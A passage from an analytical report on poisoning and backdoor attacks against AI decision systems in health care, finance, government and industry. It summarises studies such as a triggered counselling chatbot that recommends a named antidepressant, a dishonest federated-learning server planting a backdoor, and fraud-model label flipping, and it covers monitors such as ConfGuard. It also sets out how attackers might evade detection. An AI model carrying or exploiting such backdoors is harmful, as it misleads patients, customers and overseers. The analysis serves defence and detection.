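*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) describes a backdoor that patients set off unwittingly, unlike the attacks on the loan model, in which an accomplice put the trigger into his own application. Two attackers contribute conversations to the training data of a counselling chatbot, one as the patient and the other as the counsellor. Their trigger is an ordinary expression of severe distress. Once in use, the chatbot recommends a named antidepressant to patients who happen to describe their feelings that way.

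The researchers tested two open models, each fine-tuned on two Chinese counselling datasets, with 134 triggered conversations. The models named an antidepressant in 8% to 19% of the tests when the training data included 100 poisoned dialogues, and in 82% to 92% when it included 500. Clean models never named one. In conversations without the trigger, the poisoned models recommended a drug less than 0.5% of the time, and their counselling scored about as well as before.

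A second version of the attack spreads the recommendation over three replies. The chatbot first comforts the patient, then brings up medication, and finally names the drug. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the models completed all three steps in 57% to 66% of the tests. This version is less reliable, but a patient might find the advice more natural.

Xia and colleagues report that less than 0.6% of the training data was poisoned, but they count single replies. The two datasets contained 4,759 and 2,382 genuine dialogues, so 500 poisoned dialogues would make up about 10% of all dialogues in the first and 17% in the second. A developer might well notice that two contributors had supplied so much of the data, but the filters in the study examined the content of the dialogues and kept nearly all the poisoned ones.

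AI models also judged whether each attack had succeeded, and one of them, GPT-4o, had helped to write the poisoned dialogues. The researchers checked a sample of the judgements by hand. They measured the chatbot's replies, not what patients did next. This kind of chatbot cannot prescribe, so the attack would change a treatment only if a doctor agreed to the patient's request for the drug or the patient got it some other way.

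### Eight projected attacks

These experiments measure success in a laboratory. To estimate what such attacks might do in a working health system, Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and constructed eight scenarios, which they call "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents". They based the scenarios' detection times on expert judgement.

| Decision at risk | What the attacker corrupts | Projected time to detection | Confidence |
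|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting pneumonia on X-rays | Images used for retraining | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Recommending drugs | Feedback used for fine-tuning | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Scheduling operations | Feedback to the scheduling agent | 3–6 months | Medium |
| Diagnosing rare cancers from tissue | One hospital's contribution to a shared model | Over a year | Medium |
| Several clinical decisions | Health records, through staged visits by fake patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
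| Allocating donor organs | Records of past allocations | 3–5 years | Low |
| Allocating intensive-care beds in a crisis | Records of past crises | Over a year | Low |
| Any decision that uses a vendor's medical model | The vendor's pretraining data | Over a year | Medium |

Medium confidence means that studies in related fields support the scenario, and low confidence means that Abtahi and colleagues extrapolated with significant uncertainty. They gave none of the eight scenarios high confidence, which required direct support from health care studies.

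The last scenario is the clearest example of supply chain compromise. An attacker puts 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples into the data a vendor uses to train a medical model. The vendor sells the model to between 50 and 200 institutions, each of which fine-tunes it for local use without removing the resulting backdoor. The number of institutions is an assumption about the vendor's market. It is plausible that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning, but not certain, because the experiments on fine-tuning had mixed results.

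The detection times deserve even more caution. Abtahi and colleagues give a common range of 6 to 12 months in their abstract, 6 to 24 months in part of their results, and "often 12-24+ months" in their conclusions. There are no real cases to time, so nobody can say which range is closest. They are reasonable planning assumptions for a hospital deciding how long to keep old model versions and logs, but they should not be used as measured values in a risk calculation.

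Some scenarios also rest on a doubtful assumption. Abtahi and colleagues argue that 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million could make a model miss pneumonia in one demographic group, because the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples and not on their share. That rule comes mostly from experiments with triggers, which are marks that genuine samples lack. Without a trigger, false labels about a real group have to outweigh the true ones. If 100,000 of the million images come from the group and 5% of those show pneumonia, the model would train on 250 false labels alongside 5,000 correctly labelled pneumonia images from the same group. An attack on a whole group would probably need many more poisoned images, unless the attacker also added a trigger.

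### Why patients' outcomes reveal a shift slowly

The projected delays are still plausible for some decisions, because medical errors often take a long time to discover. A wrong prediction of death in hospital becomes apparent within days or weeks, although successful treatment can make a correct warning look mistaken. But if a model misses an early lung tumour, the patient may feel well for another year or more, and the hospital counts the scan as a correct negative until the cancer is found.

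Small groups add to the delay. Suppose a hospital's model normally misses a share p of the early cancers in some group of patients, and an attack raises that share by d. After n cancers, the number of standard deviations by which the misses exceed the normal level is about

z = d × √(n ÷ (p × (1 − p))).

If the model normally misses 20% of such cancers and the attack raises this to 30%, a hospital with 40 cases a year will see 12 misses instead of eight. That is 1.6 standard deviations above the normal number, which could be chance. The hospital needs 144 cases, or 3.6 years of them, before the difference reaches three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a deviation seriously. It also has to wait for the missed cancers to be discovered.

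If 50 hospitals use the same compromised model and each has 40 cancers a year, their combined data include 2,000 cancers after one year, and z reaches 11. Abtahi and colleagues are right that no single institution would see the whole pattern of a supplier attack. But the scale that makes such an attack so harmful also makes it much easier to detect statistically, if someone combines the hospitals' data.

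Even a clear excess of misses isn't enough to identify an attacker, because it may look like an existing disparity. For decades, a standard formula for kidney function included a race correction that delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation, although nobody had tampered with the formula. US transplant rules dropped the correction only in 2022. An investigator who found a similar pattern in a new model would suspect biased training data first, and would usually be right. Organ allocation combines all these difficulties because the United States performs about 40,000 transplants a year, survival is measured in years, and it would be unethical to test a suspicion by giving organs to the wrong patients.

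### What privacy law permits

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law makes detection even harder. In their scenario with fake patients, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and give scripted medical histories. Each record looks genuine by itself, so the hospital can discover the coordination only by comparing patients. They say that the US health privacy law, HIPAA, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict such comparisons unless the hospital has consent or another legal basis. They add that the hospital may need the results of a comparison to justify making it.

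Privacy law can permit a hospital to audit a model using patient records. HIPAA allows a hospital to use its patients' records without their authorisation for "health care operations", which include quality assessment. Checking whether a model misses more cancers in one group than in another fits that description. The GDPR is stricter about health data, but it allows processing in the public interest to ensure the quality and safety of health care and medical devices, if EU or national law provides a basis with suitable safeguards. Its restriction on automated decisions concerns decisions about a person. Auditing a model does not involve such a decision, but using a system to flag suspected fake patients and turn them away would.

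Abtahi and colleagues themselves acknowledge that both laws permit processing for health care operations and legitimate security interests, and they describe the difficulties as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. Their argument is stronger as a description of how hospitals behave. They write that most institutions avoid large-scale searches for anomalies in identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

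Hospitals that use a compromised vendor model could avoid much of the problem by sharing totals. In the cancer example, each hospital needs to report only how many cancers it found in each group and how many of those the model had missed. Totals for very small groups need careful handling, because a count of one or two can identify a patient.

Federated learning protects the privacy of patient records but can also give an attacker a new opportunity. Each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own records and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studies a dishonest operator of that server. The operator reconstructed approximate training examples from the changes and used them to plant a backdoor that made a medical model recommend a particular clinic. The attack worked nearly 100% of the time, with almost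 no loss of quality on ordinary questions, and the operator had to reconstruct examples from only 5% to 20% of the changes.

The reconstruction mattered because the backdoor was less effective when built from other medical text. In a comparison with four participants, it worked 95% of the time when the researchers built it from the participants' own data and 32% of the time when they used a public medical dataset. Keeping the records inside the hospitals therefore did not stop the server's operator from learning enough about the records to change the advice patients received.

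### What device rules require and what they leave to the hospital

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI products as medical devices. If a device contains software and can connect to the internet, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires its manufacturer to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, to provide security updates, and to list the software components, including commercial and open-source ones. A hospital could use the list to check whether the device contains a compromised library. Because the list covers software, it would not necessarily show who trained a third-party model inside the device, or on what data.

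The rules address poisoning less strongly. The FDA named it as a threat to AI devices in draft guidance in January 2025, but guidance does not bind manufacturers. Reviewing the rules as of late 2025, Abtahi and colleagues found that the FDA's framework focuses on performance drift rather than resistance to attackers. They propose that regulators require tests for poisoning both before and after a device goes on sale.

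The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art in information security and to specify the security measures that a hospital's own network needs. Abtahi and colleagues found no specific requirement for adversarial testing in that regulation or in the EU AI Act, although the Act lists data poisoning among the attacks that high-risk systems must guard against.

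A US manufacturer can agree on a plan for updates with the FDA in advance, stating what it may change and how it will test the result, and can then release those updates without a new application. In the EU, an outside certification body must approve significant changes to higher-risk devices. Either process can catch an update that makes a model generally worse, but both would probably miss a backdoor.

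The US and EU both hold the manufacturer responsible for the finished device, including any model it bought from another company. However, US law excludes from device regulation much administrative and record-keeping software, as well as some decision support software whose reasoning a doctor can review independently. An AI scribe that only writes notes may therefore reach a hospital without FDA review, even though its notes are later used to train other models. In the EU, a hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid outside certification under certain conditions, but it must still meet the basic safety requirements.

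The hospital also controls parts of the decision system that did not come from a manufacturer, such as local guidelines it adds to a retrieval corpus. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* advises health systems to check where retrieved documents come from, compare outputs with biomedical knowledge bases and test models with deliberate misinformation. For tools already in use, it describes instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note as often more pressing than poisoned training data. This seems right for a single hospital, since an attacker can plant such a note without waiting for anyone to train a model.

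Hospital contracts commonly limit what a supplier may do with patient data. These terms protect confidentiality but do little to establish whether the supplier's model has changed a diagnosis. Abtahi and colleagues warn that legal and contractual barriers can prevent close investigation of a proprietary model. A hospital would therefore need to secure access to old model versions and records of updates when it buys the product, because a vendor under suspicion has strong reasons to refuse.

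## Decisions in finance and public administration

Banks, insurers and public agencies rarely meet the people they decide about. Instead, a model scores a record, such as a loan application, a card payment or a tax return, and a rule then accepts it, refuses it or queues it for human review. An attacker may want the system to miss a bad case or to stop a good one. These two errors hurt different people, some of whom are much more likely to notice than others.

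### Who gains and who notices

| Decision | Who gains from a missed case | Who would notice the miss | Who loses from a false alarm or refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | A borrower who never meant to repay | The lender, when payments stop | The applicant, and the lender that forgoes the interest |
| Card fraud | The thief | The cardholder, often within days | The cardholder and the shop |
| Money laundering | The launderer | Often nobody | A customer who loses an account |
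| Insurance claims | The false claimant | Often nobody | The honest claimant |

Money laundering is probably the easiest of these to hide, because no customer loses money when a transfer goes undetected. False alarms are hard to trace too. US and UK law forbid a bank to tell customers that it has reported them as suspicious, so someone whose account is closed after a false alert may never learn why. A US lender must tell a refused applicant the main reasons, but if an attacker has altered the model, those reasons describe the attacker's rule for refusing applicants.

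An insurer saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up. It therefore has less reason to look for a fault that makes its system refuse too many claims than for one that makes it pay too many.

An attacker can also hide a bad case without changing its score, by moving harmless cases above it. Suppose a bank's investigators review the 1,000 highest-scoring alerts each day, and 100 of these are real laundering, spread evenly through the list. If the attacker moves 500 harmless payments to the top, the investigators reach only the first 500 of the original alerts and miss 50 of the 100 real cases. They would still review 1,000 alerts a day, so the bank's best clue would be that the share that turn out to be laundering has fallen from 10% to 5%.

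### Flipping 5% of the labels

In *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models*, Kure, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on one million insurance claims to detect fraud. They report that the model caught 88% of fraudulent claims when trained on clean labels, but only 47% after they flipped 5% of the labels. Out of 1,000 fraudulent claims, an insurer would then miss 530 instead of 120. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat this result as confirmation that random label errors can cause severe failures in finance in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, a survey of attacks on financial AI.

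However, the study's figures do not fit together. If s is the share of claims that are fraudulent, then

accuracy = s × recall + (1 − s) × (1 − false positive rate).

The reported results are inconsistent because they imply different shares of fraud in the same set of test claims. The clean model's accuracy of 97.2%, recall of 88% and false positive rate of 0.5% require 20% of the claims to be fraudulent. The poisoned model's figures of 74.5%, 47% and 2.8% require 45%. Calculating the share from the reported precision instead gives about 2% for the clean model and 3.5% for the poisoned one.

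Kure and colleagues are also unclear about which labels they flipped. In one place they say they flipped 5% of both fraud and non-fraud labels, and in another, 5% of the fraud labels. The second version would leave 95% of the fraud labels unchanged, and it is hard to see how that could halve the model's recall.

The paper describes simulating the poisoning before splitting the data into training and test sets, so the test labels may have been wrong too. If they were, the model may have been better than it looked. Suppose 5% of 100,000 test claims are fraudulent and 5% of all labels are flipped. The test set then labels 9,500 claims as fraud, and half of them are honest. A model that still catches 88% of real fraud would appear to catch only about 44%. This would explain the fall in recall, but not the fall in precision from 79% to 38%.

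Random forests held up much better in other experiments. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, flipped 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels in two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The random forest lost at most 0.75 percentage points of accuracy, while two simpler models lost up to about seven. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), a random forest's accuracy fell gradually and almost linearly as the share of flipped labels rose to about 60%.

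Fraud detection may still be more vulnerable to wrong labels than image classification, because fraud is rare. The ten kinds of image in Khan and Abusaqer's datasets were about equally common, so most labels of each kind stayed correct even when one in five was wrong. If 2% of 100,000 claims are fraudulent and an attacker flips 5% of all labels at random, about 1,900 fraudulent claims keep their label and about 4,900 honest claims are labelled as fraud. Most of the claims labelled as fraud in the training data are then honest. A large loss of recall is therefore plausible, but the fall from 88% to 47% is not a reliable estimate of its size.

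Random flipping is also an inefficient attack. Zeng and colleagues' survey describes an experiment on trading models in which Gallagher and colleagues flipped the buy and sell labels of the 10% of examples where this would do the most damage, and losses rose by more than 130%. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues added a few bad examples each time a model was retrained. On artificial data, the error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten and 30% after 15. Many fraud models learn continually from new cases, so a bank could check one after ten rounds of a similar attack and find little sign of a problem.

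### Backdoors in fraud and decision models

A thief who plants a backdoor in a fraud model wants the model to keep working well on other people's transactions. In Khan and Abusaqer's image tests, backdoors worked at least 96.7% of the time and usually lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) planted backdoors in models trained on tabular data, including a public set of 284,807 card transactions. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the training data, the four models gave the attacker's chosen answer for more than 99.7% of the transactions with the trigger, and their ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

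As with the backdoor that predicted survival in intensive care, the result is much less impressive when the attacker's chosen answer is already the common one. A thief wants transactions labelled "legitimate", but about 99.8% of them are legitimate anyway, so a 99.9% success rate is little evidence that the attack can hide fraud unless the test used only fraudulent transactions. The opposite attack, which labels transactions as fraud, is convincing, so the experiment is better evidence that an attacker could block honest customers' payments than that a thief could get stolen cards accepted.

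A thief would also have to make a real purchase that carries the trigger. The thief couldn't directly set most fields in this dataset, because the publisher replaced the original fields with statistical mixtures of them to protect cardholders. Loan applicants have more control because they report their own occupation and income. The attack on census records is closer to what a dishonest borrower would need. The models there predict whether someone has a high income, and with 1% poisoning the trigger produced the rarer answer, "high income", 83% to 99% of the time.

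In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in NanoJev, a small open decision model that imitates Jev, the commercial model in Dong and colleagues' permit experiments. They chose NanoJev because they could control its training. The model had three jobs: sending support requests to the right team, recognising when a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, and rating how serious a fault was. The backdoor targeted the first job, making the model send requests to the billing team whenever the trigger was present.

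The researchers trained NanoJev on 1,000 clean examples and 50 or 100 poisoned ones. They also added 125 examples from the other two jobs that contained the trigger but had correct answers, so that the backdoor would affect only the target. The trigger worked 76% to 100% of the time, compared with 2% on the original model. Accuracy on clean requests was 90% to 94%, up from 84% before the extra training, so a customer who compared the two versions would probably have chosen the backdoored one.

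Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented example in which a bank asks whether a suspicious transaction needs a fraud review and gets the answer no. The probabilities in the example are also invented, and the researchers did not test NanoJev on fraud. Their experiment shows that a backdoor can change a choice between fixed answers, which is the form many financial decisions take. It does not show that TypeSafe's own Jev contains a backdoor or that the attack would work as well on a bank's transaction records.

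### One supplier, many banks

Suppose ten banks each face a 1% chance per year that someone compromises their fraud model's supplier. With ten separate suppliers, the chance that at least one bank is affected is 9.6%, and the chance that all ten are affected in the same year is practically zero. If they share one equally secure supplier, both chances are 1%. The average number of affected banks per year is 0.1 either way, but sharing a supplier makes compromises rarer and means that each one affects all ten banks. A large supplier may have better security than ten small ones, although it is also a more attractive target.

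Sharing a model also makes institutions more likely to repeat each other's mistakes, which leaves wrongly refused applicants with less chance of approval elsewhere. If four lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all four will refuse only one good applicant in 10,000. If they all use the same compromised model, they could all refuse one in ten. Similarly, if laundered money passes through three banks that each miss half of such transfers, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time if their systems are independent, but could miss it half the time if their systems are identical.

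Real firms fall between these extremes because they use different customer data, cutoffs and fixed rules but share suppliers. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, third parties supplied a third of the AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and three companies accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named. Two banks with different suppliers may still depend on the same base model if both suppliers adapted it. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misallocate credit. The warning concerned ordinary flaws, but an attacker could exploit the same dependence.

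### What financial supervisors ask for

Supervisors have written a good deal about models and suppliers, but only some of it is binding.

| Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US guidance on model risk, April 2026 | In effect, not binding | Statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic |
| US guidance on third parties, 2023 | In effect, with a replacement proposed in September 2026 | Banks' relationships with suppliers |
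| OCC framework for examiners, November 2026 | In use, with no new requirements for banks | Mainly generative and agentic AI |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding since January 2025 | Technology risk and technology suppliers in finance |

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the guidance US banks had relied on since 2011. It advises banks to validate the models they buy as well as those they build, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret, and to keep comparing the models' outputs with actual outcomes. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks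 with more than $30 billion in assets.

Comparing outputs with outcomes would help detect a model that has become generally worse, but would do little to detect a backdoor used by twenty accomplices, or false refusals, which have no outcome to compare. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the combined risk of models that share data or methods. A bank can do this for its own models, but it usually can't see which suppliers its competitors use, so only a supervisor could assess the shared risk across the market.

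The guidance covers a random forest that flags fraud but not a language model that reads loan files. The OCC partly filled this gap in November. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, examiners may look at whether a bank tests its controls, keeps enough records to reconstruct an AI system's important actions, and can suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. Those records would be very useful after a compromise. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) notes that the framework covers uses from credit decisions to fraud detection, but that its language is largely permissive, describing what a bank "may" document.

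US supervisors are also loosening their advice on suppliers. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that they found the 2023 guidance too prescriptive and want banks to focus on how likely each supplier is to cause harm and how large that harm would be. This is sensible for most suppliers, but nobody has good figures for how likely a model is to be compromised, and a bank could easily mistake the absence of known cases for a low risk. In a separate statement, three of the agencies said they were concerned about how few companies provide small banks' core systems.

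DORA is stricter, requiring banks and insurers in the EU to keep a register of their technology contracts and consider whether they depend too heavily on one supplier. Contracts for important functions must include rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving. In November 2025, the European supervisory authorities named 19 technology companies, including the largest cloud providers, as critical to the financial sector, which puts them under direct EU oversight. DORA also requires firms to report major incidents, and its definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of data or to the services a firm provides. An insurer whose model had wrongly refused claims for a year would arguably have to report this, but only after discovering the error.

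In private, supervisors seem more worried than these texts suggest. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026), based on unnamed sources, describes US regulators asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed technology and whether they can monitor, audit and shut down their AI agents. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Most of the reported questions concern cyberattacks and agents that exceed their authority. These questions would be less likely to reveal a model that stays within its authority but gives wrong answers.

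### Choosing whom to check

Government agencies use similar scores and queues, but if an agency wrongly refuses someone, that person can't apply to a competitor. A compromised benefits model could deny money to people who need it for food and rent, many of whom can't afford a lawyer.

Tax authorities can audit only a small share of returns, so they choose those that seem most likely to contain errors. An attacker who lowered one company's risk score could save it millions, and the company would have no reason to complain about not being audited. Uneven audit selection can go unnoticed even without an attacker. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and the US Treasury estimated that the Internal Revenue Service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency does not record race, so the researchers had to estimate it from names and addresses to measure the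 gap. If an attacker shifted audits towards a group that the agency doesn't record, the change would be just as hard to detect.

In border control, a score often determines how closely an official examines a case. Until August 2020, the UK Home Office used a tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red, partly by nationality. Campaigners who challenged it in court argued that refusals made a nationality look riskier, which then led to more refusals. The Home Office withdrew the tool before the court ruled. If a compromised model's decisions feed into later scores in this way, their effect can continue after the model is replaced, because the tainted records remain.

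Police can treat a model's suggestion as stronger evidence than it is. In January 2020, Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams after face recognition software wrongly matched his old driving licence photo to blurry footage of a shop thief. They held him for about 30 hours. An attacker could produce a false match on purpose, but a suspect with an alibi can expose it. A backdoor that prevents the software from matching one wanted person would be safer for the attacker, since police expect many searches to find nothing.

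Intelligence and military analysts usually look for a second source before they trust a report. If two analysts use the same compromised model to translate, summarise or rank their material, they may agree only because both are repeating its error. Secrecy makes this worse because the people affected can't see the assessment or dispute it. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship almost led the US military to board it, which shows how close people can come to acting on a wrong answer before anyone checks it. Other states have the most to gain from compromising these models.

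### Robodebt and Horizon

Nobody has confirmed a deliberate compromise, so the best evidence on how institutions respond to wrong outputs comes from two government systems that did not use AI and failed without an attacker.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Horizon, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The system spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight | Bugs could create false shortfalls in post office accounts |
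| How long officials defended it | About four years, 2015 to 2019 | About twenty years, 1999 to 2019 |
| People affected | About 433,000 with unlawful debts | More than 900 convicted, and about 10,000 eligible for compensation |
| What finally exposed it | A court case that the government conceded | A group lawsuit that brought out internal error logs |

Robodebt checked whether people on benefits had under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only a figure for the year, which the system divided by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no job. The system treated the difference between this average and the income they had reported as undeclared income, and the person had to disprove the debt with payslips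 that might be years old. The automated system started about 20,000 checks a week, roughly as many as officials had previously made in a year.

Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging was not consistent with the law, and in March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor applied the ruling to other cases. It stopped relying on averages only in November 2019, when the Federal Court was about to hear a test case. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion and collected some A$751 million of it. In 2023, a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

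Horizon was an accounting system the Post Office bought from a company that became part of Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch liable and often prosecuted. Many sub-postmasters recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

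*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. In 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu expert had failed to tell courts about known bugs. Yet the Post Office defended Horizon until December 2019, when it lost a High Court case brought by 555 claimants. The court found that bugs could and did cause shortfalls, and Fujitsu's error logs were important evidence. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

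Both cases show that a long record of use is poor evidence that a system is right, and that an institution can dismiss thousands of complaints by handling each one separately. Someone who deliberately altered a benefits model could expect the first complaints to be dismissed in the same way. Such an attacker would also want the ability to edit records, which Fujitsu had as an upstream company.

The four-year and twenty-year delays are poor estimates of how long an attack would take to detect. People inside both organisations knew about the faults long before the organisations admitted them, so the delays largely reflect officials' resistance to bad news. An attack might be exposed sooner if officials were more honest. It might also take longer to detect, because an applicant who narrowly missed a cutoff would not know whether the decision was wrong, whereas Robodebt's victims knew what they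 had earned and the sub-postmasters knew they had not stolen anything. The faults also left evidence that outsiders could eventually examine, a simple formula in Robodebt and error logs in the Post Office's system. An attacker would try to avoid leaving such evidence, and could choose victims who were unlikely to complain or favour accomplices, who would have no reason to complain.

Both cases are also known because somebody exposed them. A comparison like this can't include unexposed failures, which may have lasted longer.

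### Bans and tests in public procurement

Some government purchasing rules exclude AI suppliers because of where they come from, while others ask for evidence about the product. In February 2025, Australia ordered its agencies to remove the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from government systems. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to exclude AI from DeepSeek and certain other companies with ties to countries such as China and Russia. The UK's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, is broader and lets the government bar any supplier it considers a threat to national security.

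There are good reasons for such bans, since a hosted model sends data abroad and a foreign government may be able to force its operator to change the model's answers. But a ban doesn't establish whether a particular model has been altered. An American model may have learned from poisoned web pages or reached an agency through a compromised library, while a Chinese model that the agency runs on its own machines may be clean. LiteLLM and Hugging Face, the targets of the best-documented attacks on AI suppliers this year, are both American companies. Bans on open models are harder to enforce than bans on hosted services, because a supplier can adapt a banned open model and sell it under another name.

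The same US defence act orders the Pentagon to develop security requirements for its AI suppliers that cover risks such as poisoned data and tampering. These requirements come much closer to protecting the integrity of decisions, although their value will depend on what suppliers have to prove. A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-22, encourages civilian agencies to buy American AI, but also calls for continued testing and for contracts that require suppliers to give notice before adding new AI features. With that notice, an agency knows when its earlier tests no longer apply. Another memorandum, from December 2025, requires agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, but a model with a backdoor could meet that standard in every test that lacks the trigger.

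Under Britain's voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, developers should secure their supply chains and document their data and models. A public body can make similar duties binding by writing them into a contract. For decisions about individuals, it would also need the right to obtain the supplier's error logs and old model versions and to disclose them to people who appeal. The sub-postmasters in the Post Office Horizon case lacked that kind of evidence for most of twenty years, and a ban on suppliers from hostile countries would not have provided it.

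## Decisions in industrial and infrastructure operations

A wrong decision in industrial operations can be harder to put right than a wrongly refused loan, which the lender can still offer, along with compensation. Leaving a worn turbine running at a power station may destroy the turbine, and perhaps kill a worker, before anyone reviews the decision. But equipment obeys physical laws that no attacker can change, so an operator can sometimes tell that an output is false without knowing the right answer.

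Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, describes where these systems use AI. Controllers beside a machine may run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads. Supervisory systems use models to find early signs of a fault and alert operators, and site-wide systems use them to predict which machines need maintenance. Language models are typically used in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant.

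A power grid operator forecasts the next day's demand and decides in advance which power stations to start, because many need hours to warm up. During the day, the operator dispatches the stations, setting each one's output to meet actual demand as cheaply as possible. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) models both stages. If the stations already running can't meet demand, the operator has to cut off some customers. Suppose a tampered forecast predicts 1,000 megawatts (MW) and the operator keeps another 50 MW in reserve. If demand reaches 1,040 MW, the error costs only money. If it reaches 1,080 MW, the operator has to cut off customers who use a total of 30 MW.

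Alarm handling depends on how rare real faults are. Suppose a model checks 10,000 readings a day, of which ten show real faults. If it raises an alarm on 1% of the normal readings, operators get about 100 false alarms a day. An attacker who raises that rate to 3% gives them about 300, and they may start ignoring the model. CISA's guidance warns that alarm errors can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns or safety incidents.

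SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure* reports a US government warning of 19 August 2026 that attacks on Siemens industrial controllers could damage equipment or endanger people. The attackers used AI to write their scripts, which is different from compromising an AI component the plant relies on. The evidence on how such a compromise alters industrial decisions therefore comes from experiments and simulations.

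### Two ways to mislead a maintenance agent

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for language-model agents that decide when machines need maintenance. The agent receives recent sensor readings, retrieves a procedure from a collection of manuals and issues a work order. A separate model estimates the machine's remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles left before it fails.

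ConfGuard protects the maintenance decision and does not address data theft. An attacker may want to suppress maintenance on a failing machine or cause unnecessary work on a healthy one. They can plant a passage in the manuals, as in the attacks on retrieval corpora, or slightly alter the sensor readings to change the remaining-life estimate, or both.

Security controls for agents usually check where data came from and whether the agent may use a particular tool. They would accept an order to overhaul a healthy engine if the order was based on a false estimate that arrived through an approved channel. ConfGuard adds a *reference monitor*, a check outside the model that every proposed action must pass and that the attacker cannot alter.

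### A rule about remaining life

ConfGuard compares each estimate of a machine's remaining life with the same machine's history. Remaining life cannot rise while a machine runs, and each cycle reduces it by at most one. The researchers cap the figure at 125 cycles, so a newer machine can stay at 125 for a while. A check that only rejected estimates outside a fixed range, such as 0 to 125, would miss an attack that raised a failing machine's estimate from 20 to 90.

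Suppose ConfGuard has accepted five estimates for an engine, all far enough below the cap that the cap has no effect. ConfGuard subtracts from each estimate the number of cycles that have passed since it was made.

| Cycles ago | Estimate at the time | Expected value now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84 | 79 |
| 4 | 82 | 78 |
| 3 | 83 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 78 |
| 1 | 81 | 80 |

The median expected value is 79. Estimates are noisy, so ConfGuard allows a tolerance, which was 18.2 cycles in the version that uses five past estimates. It therefore accepts a new estimate between 60.8 and 97.2. If an attacker lowers the estimate to 45 or raises it to 110, ConfGuard sends the case to a human planner and leaves the false value out of the history. An operator would have to start a new history after a repair, because a repair adds life.

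### Setting the rate of false alarms

A narrow tolerance stops more attacks but sends more clean cases to people. Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to escalate, on average, at most 5% of an untampered machine's windows, each a run of 30 cycles of sensor data. They first set the tolerance from individual windows, and with five past estimates the monitor escalated 14.0% of clean test windows.

Individual windows are misleading because consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles. Rejections also tend to come in runs. ConfGuard doesn't add a rejected estimate to the history, so it compares the next estimate with older values and may reject it too.

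The researchers therefore ran the monitor over the whole recorded history of each clean machine and measured the share of windows it escalated. For m machines, they chose the smallest tolerance that satisfies

(sum of the m shares + 1) ÷ (m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

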